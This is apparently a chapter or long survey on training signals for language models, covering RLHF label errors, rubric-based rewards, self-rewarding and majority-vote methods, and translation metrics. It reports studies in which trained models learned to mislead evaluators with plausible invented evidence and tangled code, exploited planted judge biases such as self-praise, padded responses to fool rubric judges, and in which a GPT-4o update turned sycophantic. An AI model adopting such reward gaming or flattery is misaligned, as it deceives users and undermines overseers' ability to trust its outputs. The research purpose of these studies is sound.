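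New labels cost little when each judgment takes seconds. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons of clips took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, not much more than the $25 of computing time for one Atari run. Longer outputs cost more to judge. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators three minutes to check an answer about a long text and paid them $3 if they were right and $1.50 if they were wrong. At those rates, 5,000 judgments would cost between $7,500 and $15,000. Judging a computer program took up to ten minutes and paid up to $9.

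Comparisons can also get harder as training proceeds. The researchers on the summarisation project agreed with one another about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons, which were between a reference summary and one from a model trained only by imitation. They agreed only about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same policy trained by reinforcement learning.

### Two ways for the judge to be wrong

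A reward model trained on human choices can misrepresent what people think, and what people think can misrepresent quality. Let h(x, y) be the average verdict that people would give on an output under the conditions in which they label, expressed on the same scale as the reward r and the true quality q. The judge's error then has two parts:

$$r-q=\underbrace{(r-h)}_{\text{reward-model error}}+\underbrace{(h-q)}_{\text{human error}}$$

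More labels reduce the first part. In experiments by Stiennon and colleagues, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. Dropping the labellers who agreed least with the researchers did not help, which suggests that even noisy labels are useful if there are enough of them.

Collecting more labels does not correct an error that most labellers make. Suppose that 60% of labellers choose "The doctor advised her about the trip" over the correct translation because it reads more naturally. If they decide independently, the majority among three labellers is wrong 65% of the time, and the majority among 101 is wrong 98% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model trained on more and more of these choices would converge to a score gap of log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, in favour of the wrong translation.

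A reward model trained on human preferences can come close to human judgment overall but fall further short when the better summary is shorter. To test their reward model, Stiennon and colleagues had labellers make small edits that improved a summary. The 6.7-billion-parameter model scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of human evaluators. When the edits also shortened the summary, the model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, against 76.4% for people.

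The gap of nearly 14 points is reward-model error, and better training data might close it. The drop among people, from 84.1% to 76.4%, may be a milder form of the same bias, in which case more labels would only teach it more precisely. (It is also possible that the shortening edits were less obvious improvements.)

Qualities other than length also sway people. Wen and colleagues cite work in which people approved flawed responses that were assertive (Hosking and colleagues), told users what they wanted to hear (Sharma and colleagues), or were wordy (Kabir and colleagues). They also cite Singhal and colleagues, who trained a model on a reward learned from upvotes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange and got longer responses of lower quality.

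### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

Wen and colleagues tested whether a policy can learn to exploit human error. They compared whether an output was correct, whether people approved it, and what score it earned in training. They used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, a coding model of the same size wrote programs for algorithmic problems.

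The question-answering model trained with one of two reward models. One had learned from human verdicts on arguments of this kind, and the other from the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses. There were too few human verdicts on programming to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise.

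The team then sampled 250 questions per task and asked people to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which was which. The 35 question-answering evaluators had the full passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens. The ten programming evaluators were students with Python experience, and they could run the code and write their own tests.

Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct. The table shows how the human verdicts changed. The last two columns cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

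| Training reward | Change in approval (points) | Verdicts wrong, before | Verdicts wrong, after | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, specialised reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Question answering, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

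With the specialised reward model, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. Lack of effort does not explain this, because evaluators of answers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and evaluators of programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests for it.

After training, the model's wrong outputs were harder to fault. Before, it often contradicted itself when it argued for a wrong answer, or invented evidence that made no sense. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented quotations and statistics more plausible. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic than before, so evaluators relied on tests instead of reading the code. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The program the model wrote for the same problem before training passed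 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers and the approval of wrong ones rose much less.

### How far the result reaches

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind these experiments and found that the question-answering model had little chance of being right. The code cut the model's input to about 480 tokens, and GPT-4o rated the shortened stories as lacking enough information to answer the questions in about 86–88% of cases. The reward models never received the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98%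 of the time.

They then reran the version with the general reward model, giving both models the full story. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which accepts longer inputs, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed around 50%.

A further run kept the new model and the reasoning but again left out part of the story. Accuracy stayed near chance, so having the full story accounts for most of the improvement. In their repeat of the original experiment, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose, but in this run it did not. Missing text alone therefore cannot explain that fall, and the choice of model or some other change in the set-up must have contributed.

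*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. They point out that popular training software commonly shortens inputs, and say they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. But their own evaluators had the story for three minutes, so the reward model had less information than the people it was supposed to represent. The question-answering runs therefore combine a large reward-model error with human error.

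This criticism applies less to the programming result. The experiment cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The two-test reward also matched the evaluators' verdicts well, with a correlation of 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between evaluators. Actual correctness correlated with their verdicts at only 0.49. A policy that exploited this reward was therefore likely to exploit people as well.

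Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so the finding that people approved more wrong outputs still holds for the models that Wen and colleagues trained. But the critique weakens the claim that ordinary training on human feedback would produce such models. Training is less likely to make a policy merely persuasive when the policy can earn reward by being right, and in the original question-answering runs it mostly could not.

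### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chandna and colleagues distinguish hired annotators from ordinary users, and accept that training on user feedback has produced misleading behaviour in deployed systems. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users. Besides flattering them, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

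The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes the thumbs data probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

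Before release, the offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the positive numbers more weight than the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

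By Sunday 27 April, early use had shown that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before each conversation) that night. On Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The user trial was a weak safeguard because such trials rely on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. A model trained to collect thumbs-up is likely to do well on these measures whether or not its answers have improved. Predicting thumbs ratings more accurately would not have helped, because users did like many of these responses when they read them, and the harm came later from what the responses encouraged. OpenAI said in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight.

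OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The company published no figures and no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't tell how much that reward contributed.

### Can better-informed evaluators reduce human error?

People make fewer mistakes if they know the criteria, have time and can get help. The summarisation project gives some evidence that knowing the criteria helps. In the earlier project by Ziegler and colleagues, the labellers' idea of quality had differed from the researchers', so Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers on shared examples, explained their own choices, answered questions in a chat room and kept monitoring agreement. On one set of comparisons, where guessing would give 50% agreement, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more than the 73% agreement among the researchers themselves.

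In this project the researchers' judgement defined the task, so the training brought the labels closer to the goal, although agreeing with researchers does not in general make a label right.

Taking the most common choice of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, because individual slips partly cancelled out. Voting would not correct a mistake that most labellers share. Discussion may help more, since one person can point out what the others missed. The researchers agreed about 95% of the time when they talked a comparison over, although some of that agreement may have come from people deferring to a confident colleague.

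Time pressure also contributes to evaluators' errors. In the question-answering task that Wen and colleagues used, the answer key comes from groups of three to five people who read the passages without a time limit. The study's evaluators had three minutes for about 5,000 tokens, several times more text than most people can read in that time. Nobody gave the same evaluators more time with the same outputs, so it is unknown how much of the error came from haste.

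The programming evaluators could run the code, wrote their own tests and earned a bonus for correct verdicts, but they still approved nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs. Wen and colleagues list stronger kinds of help, in which a language model breaks the task into parts, generates test cases, critiques the output or argues against another model. They note that most studies have not tested these methods on subtle, misleading errors, and cite work by Saunders and colleagues on model-written critiques as an exception.

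## Can a language model do the judging, even of its own answers?

Training on a language model's judgments can improve a policy, even when the policy judges its own answers. In long runs, however, the policy often learns to produce answers that the judge overrates, and a more accurate judge only partly prevents this.

### Errors in applying a rubric

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways in which training on a rubric score can fail. The judge may credit criteria that the response does not meet, or the rubric may leave out something important.

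In one study, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the same responses against the same rubrics, but its verdicts were not used in training. On the untrained model's responses, GPT-4o-mini's verdicts matched the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. GPT-OSS-120B's matched on 92% of both.

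Every 25 training steps, the team measured what share, by weight, of the criteria the judge had credited since the last check the whole panel rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed about the same rise as the smaller one when trained on the medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

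The share could rise even if the policy exploited nothing new, because false credits make up more of the new credit once real improvement slows. Other measures suggest that the policy did get slightly worse. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36. The policy's score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, rose from 0.21 to 0.29 by step 200 and fell to 0.28 by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the HealthBench score reached 0.32 and stayed there.

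Language models sorted the 53,447 false credits from the four runs by cause. In 36% of cases, the judge had accepted a response that met only part of a compound criterion. For example, a judge might credit a letter to a landlord with "asks for a repair by a certain date" when the letter asks for a repair but gives no date. In 35%, the judge had credited something the response never stated, and in 29% it had accepted text on the right topic that did not make the required claim. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of causes was nearly the same.

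The panel can also be wrong. Its three members scored between 79 and 81 on a version of F1 on a separate set of responses that medical and science experts had marked, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80. The panel may therefore have rejected some criteria that GPT-OSS-120B was right to credit. The evidence against GPT-4o-mini is stronger, because it scored 75 to 76.

Calling three large models at every check is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They put the rubric C in the policy's prompt, sampled responses y, and compared how probable the policy found these responses with and without the rubric in view:

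$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,C)}\left[\frac{\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi(y\mid x,C)}{|y|}\right]$$

The closer Δ is to zero, the more the policy's responses without the rubric resemble those it would write with the rubric. In each of the four runs, Δ correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 or higher and peaked within 100 steps of that score's peak, whereas GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising almost to the end. A developer could use the peak in Δ to decide when to stop training. But Δ measures how close the policy has come to responses written to satisfy the rubric, so it can't reveal a fault in the rubric.

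### What the rubric leaves out

In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel's models also compared responses from the trained policy with those from the untrained one. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. The table shows their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

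| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Factual correctness | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| Conciseness | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| Relevance | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| Safety | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Overall | 4.9 | 3.9 |

Mahmoud and colleagues think the content of the rubrics may explain the reversal. Criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. An expert can list the facts a good answer should mention, but not every way an answer could be false or irrelevant. During training, the share of presence criteria that responses met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of other criteria met fell from 52% to 50%. The average response grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more incorrect claims.

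A better judge still helped. The overall rating fell by about 1 point with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge and by 2.3 points with GPT-4o-mini. In science, it fell by 0.3 and 1.7 points, respectively.

The size of the reversal depends partly on the instructions for judging without a rubric. These required the models to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer, which favours the untrained policy's style. No physicians or patients compared the responses, and each training run used a single random seed. The evidence for the explanation is also only correlational, since nobody trained a policy on the same rubrics with more weight on errors.

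The HealthBench results show a milder form of the same problem. Training raised the policy's score by about half on HealthBench's rubrics, which put 22.5% of their weight on errors and unwanted content. But when the panel's models judged the responses without the rubrics, they rated the trained policy's slightly worse than the untrained policy's, 4.4 against 4.6 overall. A higher score on an independent rubric therefore does not by itself show that responses have improved.

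### Planting a bias in the judge

Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL in which they choose the bias. One judge scores the response by the rubric, and a second looks for a single planted feature:

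$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{rubric}}(x,y)+\alpha\,b(y)$$

Here b is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 otherwise, and α was 0.5 in the main runs. Because CHERRL records the two scores separately, researchers can see when the policy starts earning the bonus instead of improving at the task.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions from HealthBench and on an instruction-following dataset. Qwen3.5-27B served as both judges. The planted feature was a set of specific words, an output format, a blessing phrase or praise for the response itself. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations of dataset and feature.

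They then asked why some biases are easier to discover. For the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, they calculated how strongly each feature went together with doing the task well:

$$\text{odds ratio}=\frac{s/(1-s)}{u/(1-u)}$$

Here s is the share of successful responses (those with a rubric score above 0.5) that have the feature, and u is the share of unsuccessful ones that have it. If s is 20% and u is 10%, the odds ratio is 0.25/0.11, or 2.25. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in unsuccessful responses.

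| Planted preference | Task | Odds ratio | Start of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | Medical | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Specific words | Medical | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Specific words | Instructions | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Output format | Instructions | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | Step 478 |

Features with a ratio near 1 or above were exploited early, probably because training on the task did not discourage them. Self-praise was more common in poor responses, so the rubric score discouraged it at first. How often the policy produces a feature must matter too, as Lyu and colleagues found with their exposure measure. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two unexploited biases, blessing phrases in instruction following and the output format in medicine, were too rare. With only six exploited cases and one small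 model, we cannot separate the effects of frequency and the odds ratio using the table.

Once a policy has found a bias in the judge, how quickly it exploits that bias depends on how easily it can produce the favored feature. When simply asked for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the specific words, blessing phrases and self-praise in at least 95% of attempts, but the output format in only 66%. The output format also spread much more slowly in training, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring responses, whether α was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.

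A bias that the policy takes a long time to exploit can still do the most damage. Training on the medical rubric without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for self-praise, which the policy exploited later than the other biases, the score fell to 36.1. The biases it exploited earlier left the score at 43.2 and 44.4. A short trial run that shows no exploitation is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe.

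### When easy points make up for a critical failure

Even if the judge applies every criterion correctly, adding up the points can give the worse response a higher score. Suppose a user reports chest pain. The rubric gives 3 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 1 point each for asking about other symptoms, naming possible causes and advising rest. It also gives 1 point each for advice on diet, exercise, stress and check-ups. A response that meets only the first four criteria scores 6/10, while one that meets every criterion except the ambulance scores 7/10.

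*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes a method called ProRubric, which groups related criteria and awards a group's points only if the response meets every criterion in it. If the first four criteria form an urgent group worth 6 points and the lifestyle advice forms another worth 4, the first response still scores 6/10. The second loses all 6 points for the urgent group and scores 4/10.

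Grouping also changes what the policy gains from each criterion. If a response meets the criteria in a group independently of one another, with probabilities p_j, the expected reward grows with p_i at the rate

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial p_i}=\frac{W_g}{W}\prod_{j\neq i}p_j$$

where W_g is the weight of the group and W that of the whole rubric. With simple addition, each one-point criterion in the example has a fixed rate of 0.1. In the urgent group, the rate is 0.6 × 0.5³, or 0.075, if the policy meets each of the other three criteria half the time. If it meets each of them 90% of the time, the rate is 0.44. The reward therefore encourages the policy to complete a group rather than collect isolated points.

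ProRubric uses a language model to sort each rubric into two to five groups before training. It also gives each group a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", that cancels the group's points. (Rubric Dropout, by contrast, omits some criteria at random during training.)

The paper's main experiment trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts and measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each case, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that training did not use, such as whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in other text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored both.

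| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum, with responses about 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Adding up the criteria improved coverage by 5.5 points but cut appropriateness by more than half. The resulting policy replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, while the ProRubric policy met both with 5,300 characters.

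The flaw was detectable before training. On 300 clinical cases, naming a rubric item without discussing it raised the additive reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Under ProRubric, naming an item raised the reward by only 2.2 points, and deleting the advice lowered it by 2.2.

Grouping the unchanged criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so the addition step causes part of the loss. It doesn't explain all of the loss, because ProRubric remained 17 points below the untrained model. ProRubric still adds up its group scores, so in the chest-pain example a response gains 4 points for unrequested lifestyle advice. Its responses averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. The missing penalties that Mahmoud and colleagues describe could explain some of the remaining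 loss.

Ordinary fine-tuning on a published set of responses to the same kind of medical prompts raised appropriateness to 66.3, well above that of every policy trained by reinforcement learning. But the fine-tuned model's score on a medical exam fell from 65.2 to 59.5, while ProRubric's stayed at 65.1. The loss of appropriateness appeared only when developers turned rubrics into a reward, so the responses themselves evidently did not cause it.

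The results varied between fields. With the additive reward, appropriateness also fell in science and dialogue but rose by 16 points in writing. The results also depend partly on the judge. When two language models compared responses without a rubric, both preferred the untrained model in medicine, one in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%. In science, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90% of pairs and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 1%, and no human readers settled the disagreement.

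### Rewarding agreement and confidence

A policy's own outputs can also supply the reward, with no outside judge. In majority voting, the method behind test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the model answers each question several times and every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward:

$$\hat a=\arg\max_a\sum_{k=1}^{G}\mathbb{1}[a_k=a],\qquad r_k=\mathbb{1}[a_k=\hat a]$$

𝟙 is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The formula contains no information about which answer is correct, so its effect depends on the answers the model already tends to produce.

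Suppose a model samples nine answers to a question that has one right and one wrong answer, and each sample is rewarded if it matches the majority. If each sample has a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right 90% of the time, but if each has a 30% chance, the majority is right only 10% of the time. Suppose each round of training then sets the model's chance of giving an answer to that answer's chance of winning the vote. Accuracy on the first question rises from 70% to 90% and then to 99.9%, while accuracy on the second falls from 30% to 10% and then to 0.1%. Real updates are smaller, but on average they push in the same directions. Once all nine samples agree, every reward is 1, so GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from and cannot correct a wrong consensus.

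A model that is wrong most of the time can still benefit from majority voting over its own answers. If 30% of its answers are right and the rest are spread evenly over seven different mistakes, each mistake gets only 10%, so the right answer wins the vote given enough samples. Majority voting is dangerous when the model keeps repeating the same mistake, because that mistake can win instead.

Confidence rewards work with a single answer. One version rewards low entropy, meaning that the model puts most of its probability on a few possible next word-pieces:

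$$r(x,y)=-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}H_t,\qquad H_t=-\sum_v \pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})\log\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here v runs over all possible word-pieces. If the model gives two digits a probability of 50% each, the entropy at that point is 0.69. If it gives one of them a probability of 99%, the entropy is 0.06, whether that digit is right or wrong. A related reward, self-certainty, measures how far the model is from giving every word-piece the same probability.

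*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared these rewards by training with GRPO on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, with eight answers per problem. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, instruction following and general knowledge.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 24.0 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
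| Low entropy | 33.5 | 27.7 | 41.2 |
| Self-certainty | 29.8 | 28.4 | 41.0 |
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Language-model judge | 34.0 | 30.9 | 41.6 |
| True answers | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

Every reward improved the two Qwen models, but *Spurious Rewards* found that Qwen models can also improve with random rewards. These gains are therefore weak evidence that agreement or confidence indicates a correct answer. Llama gained almost nothing from the self-certainty reward and got slightly worse with the low-entropy reward.

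The confidence rewards, low entropy and self-certainty, also failed to produce lasting gains, as accuracy on held-out problems rose and then collapsed with continued training. With majority voting, progress was noisy, and in the smallest model the number of different answers per problem quickly fell towards one. A variant called CoReward rewards answers that match the majority answer to a reworded version of the question. Chen and colleagues think this usually delays the collapse without preventing it, since the model can learn the same bad shortcut for both versions.

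### Asking the model whether it is right

A model can also read its own answer and judge it. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan and colleagues, 2024) belongs to a group of methods in which a language model replaces people in choosing between responses. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, instead ask a general question q about each response, such as "Is the answer correct?", and reward the response according to the probability that the evaluator would reply "Yes":

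$$r(x,y)=\log \pi_{\text{eval}}(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,q)$$

In the first experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base was both policy and evaluator, so each update to the policy also changed the evaluator. The model trained on grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K without seeing the correct answers. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching a run rewarded for correct answers. An evaluator frozen at the start of training worked about as well, so updating the evaluator did no visible harm in this short run. These problems suit the method because checking simple arithmetic is easier than working out the solution.

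The team then kept training the model long after its accuracy had levelled off. The reward kept rising, but accuracy dropped sharply. The model's reasoning became formulaic, with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", or repeated the final answer many times. This text made the evaluator likely to output "Yes" for a wrong solution, much as trivial strings did with the verifiers described earlier.

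Averaging the verdicts of four evaluators (the policy itself and frozen Llama, SmolLM3 and Mistral models) made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. The policy still learned to produce patterns that most of the evaluators accepted, so their weaknesses must have overlapped.

Giving the evaluator the correct answers to a small share of training prompts worked much better. Accuracy remained stable through the extended run when the evaluator had correct answers for 10% of prompts, and declined slightly but did not collapse when it had them for 1%. Rentschler and Roberts think these answers keep the evaluator's standard of correctness from drifting.

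The logarithm in the reward may also help explain why 1% was enough. Suppose an empty phrase raises the probability of "Yes" from 90% to 99%, which adds about 0.1 to the reward. Suppose also that the probability is 1 in 100,000 for a wrong answer on a prompt where the evaluator can detect the error. The reward for that answer is about 11.5 lower than for a correct one with a probability near 100%, and this difference outweighs the phrase's gains on 99 other prompts. The method subtracts the group average from each reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so large differences keep their full effect. The usual GRPO normalisation would shrink them, and 1% might then be too little. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the result comes from one small model on easy problems with clear answers.

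An evaluator can also judge qualities that an answer key misses. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts included the true answer with each training question. A policy rewarded only for correct answers learned to justify whatever answer it received, even a random one. A policy trained with an evaluator that was asked whether the solution followed logically reached over 80% accuracy when test prompts contained random answers.

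For reading-comprehension questions, the team combined self-evaluation with true answers by adding a reward for answers that the text supports. Accuracy on a separate test of faithfulness to the text rose to 70%, compared with 62% for training on true answers alone. But average accuracy on the original kinds of question was lower, at 57% against 62%, mainly because accuracy on one dataset fell from 51% to 24%.

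### Letting a vote propose and a proof decide

The JURY-RL method of Chen and colleagues needs no known answers, but it works only where a computer can check a proof. The policy answers a problem eight times, and the most common answer becomes the candidate. Language models translate the problem and this answer into Lean, a formal language for mathematics, and try to prove that the answer is right. If Lean accepts the proof, every response with that answer receives a reward of 1 and the others receive 0. Checking only one candidate per problem reduces the computation needed.

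A failed proof does not show that the answer is wrong, since the translation or the search for a proof may have failed. Giving every response 0 would be safe but would teach the policy nothing. JURY-RL instead uses a substitute reward called ResZero:

$$r_k=\begin{cases}-c\,\alpha+c\,\alpha^2 & \text{if response } k \text{ gave the majority answer}\\ \alpha\,(z_k-\bar z)+c\,\alpha^2 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

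Here α is the majority's share of the responses and c is 0.01. For a response outside the majority, z_k is the share of the other minority responses that gave the same answer, and z̄ is the average of these values. The rewards in each group add up to zero.

Suppose five responses give the answer 12, two give 15 and one gives 20, and Lean cannot confirm 12. The rewards are −0.002 for each 12, +0.108 for each 15 and −0.204 for the 20. GRPO's normalisation turns these into advantages of about −0.03, +1.20 and −2.26. The update barely affects 12 and mainly promotes 15, so it still rewards agreement that nobody has verified. If the three minority answers were all different, each would get an advantage of +1.29 and each 12 would get −0.77, so the policy would move away from 12.

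Training with JURY-RL gave average scores of 35.4 for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, 31.9 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 43.9 for Qwen2.5-7B. These scores are within 0.4 points of those from training on the true answers, and higher than those from majority-vote, confidence and language-model-judge rewards. Models trained with JURY-RL also kept producing a wider range of answers during training than models trained with majority voting.

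For Qwen2.5-7B, JURY-RL tied with training on true answers, but the scores differed by test. Training on true answers averaged 48.4 across the five mathematics benchmarks, against 46.9 for JURY-RL, while JURY-RL led on a test of general knowledge by 50.0 to 45.1. In a separate comparison based on single attempts, JURY-RL scored higher in mathematics, by 48.1 to 46.6, so neither method has a clear lead.

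Chen and colleagues also tested other rewards for cases where the proof fails. On Qwen2.5-7B, giving every response 0 produced an average of 43.2, 0.7 points below ResZero, so most of the benefit on that model seems to come from the proof check. On the two smaller models, ResZero's advantage was 1.9 and 1.2 points.

Rewarding the majority answer after a failed proof gave an average score of 34.2 on Qwen2.5-7B, which the team presents as evidence that false consensus causes collapse. As described, however, this version rewards the majority answer whether or not Lean confirms it. That makes it the same as plain majority voting, which scored 41.4. The seven-point gap must come from chance or another difference between the runs, so gaps of one or two points between methods deserve caution.

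The proof check made mistakes. Of the answers it accepted, 84.5% were correct, compared with 75.9% for a language-model judge. But it accepted only 88.0% of the correct answers, while the judge accepted 96.1%. Chen and colleagues attribute the proof check's errors to the steps before the proof, especially the translation into Lean, because a valid proof of a mistranslated problem doesn't establish anything about the original one.

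## How do the signals compare when the rest of the training is the same?

In a fair comparison of training signals, all runs start from the same model, use the same inputs and algorithm, and differ only in the reward. A few experiments come close. Most of them grade the trained models with a metric or language model that resembles one of the rewards, so the choice of measure can determine which reward looks best.

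### Word overlap and quality estimation in translation

*MT-R1-Zero* (Feng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) trained two Qwen2.5 base models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on 13,130 Chinese–English examples, using GRPO with eight outputs per input and no KL penalty. The reward was BLEU against a human reference in one run, the score from the 2023 version of CometKiwi in another, and the sum of the two in a third. Every run also penalised outputs in the wrong format.

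The table shows the 7B model's results. No run optimised XCOMET, which the team computed with references.

| Reward | Into English: BLEU | CometKiwi | XCOMET | Into Chinese: BLEU | CometKiwi | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 18.2 | 68.3 | 85.0 | 31.1 | 63.4 | 69.8 |
| BLEU | 23.6 | 65.4 | 82.1 | 40.1 | 64.6 | 70.2 |
| CometKiwi | 16.6 | 71.7 | 86.1 | 23.1 | 72.1 | 79.4 |
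| Sum of both | 24.0 | 70.8 | 86.2 | 41.0 | 69.4 | 76.4 |

Each reward raised its own metric, but training on CometKiwi lowered BLEU. Training on BLEU lowered XCOMET for translation into English and hardly changed it for translation into Chinese. The conflict was sharper in the 3B model, where BLEU for translation into Chinese rose from 15.9 to 33.7 while XCOMET fell from 67.1 to 65.7.

On three language pairs absent from training, the model averaged 76.6 on XCOMET when trained on BLEU, 82.4 when trained on CometKiwi and 82.0 when trained on their sum. By this measure, quality estimation worked better than word overlap, but XCOMET comes from the same research group as CometKiwi and was trained on similar human ratings. No human readers compared the translations.

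Training on the summed reward produced a higher BLEU score than training on BLEU alone in both directions and at both model sizes, by 0.4 to 2.6 points. This may be because BLEU gives many translations of a sentence nearly the same low score, while CometKiwi can still separate them. (*Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models* had a similar result with COMET-QE.) Feng and colleagues present the sum as the best balance, based on an average of the three metrics. That average favours this run because it includes both metrics the run was trained on.

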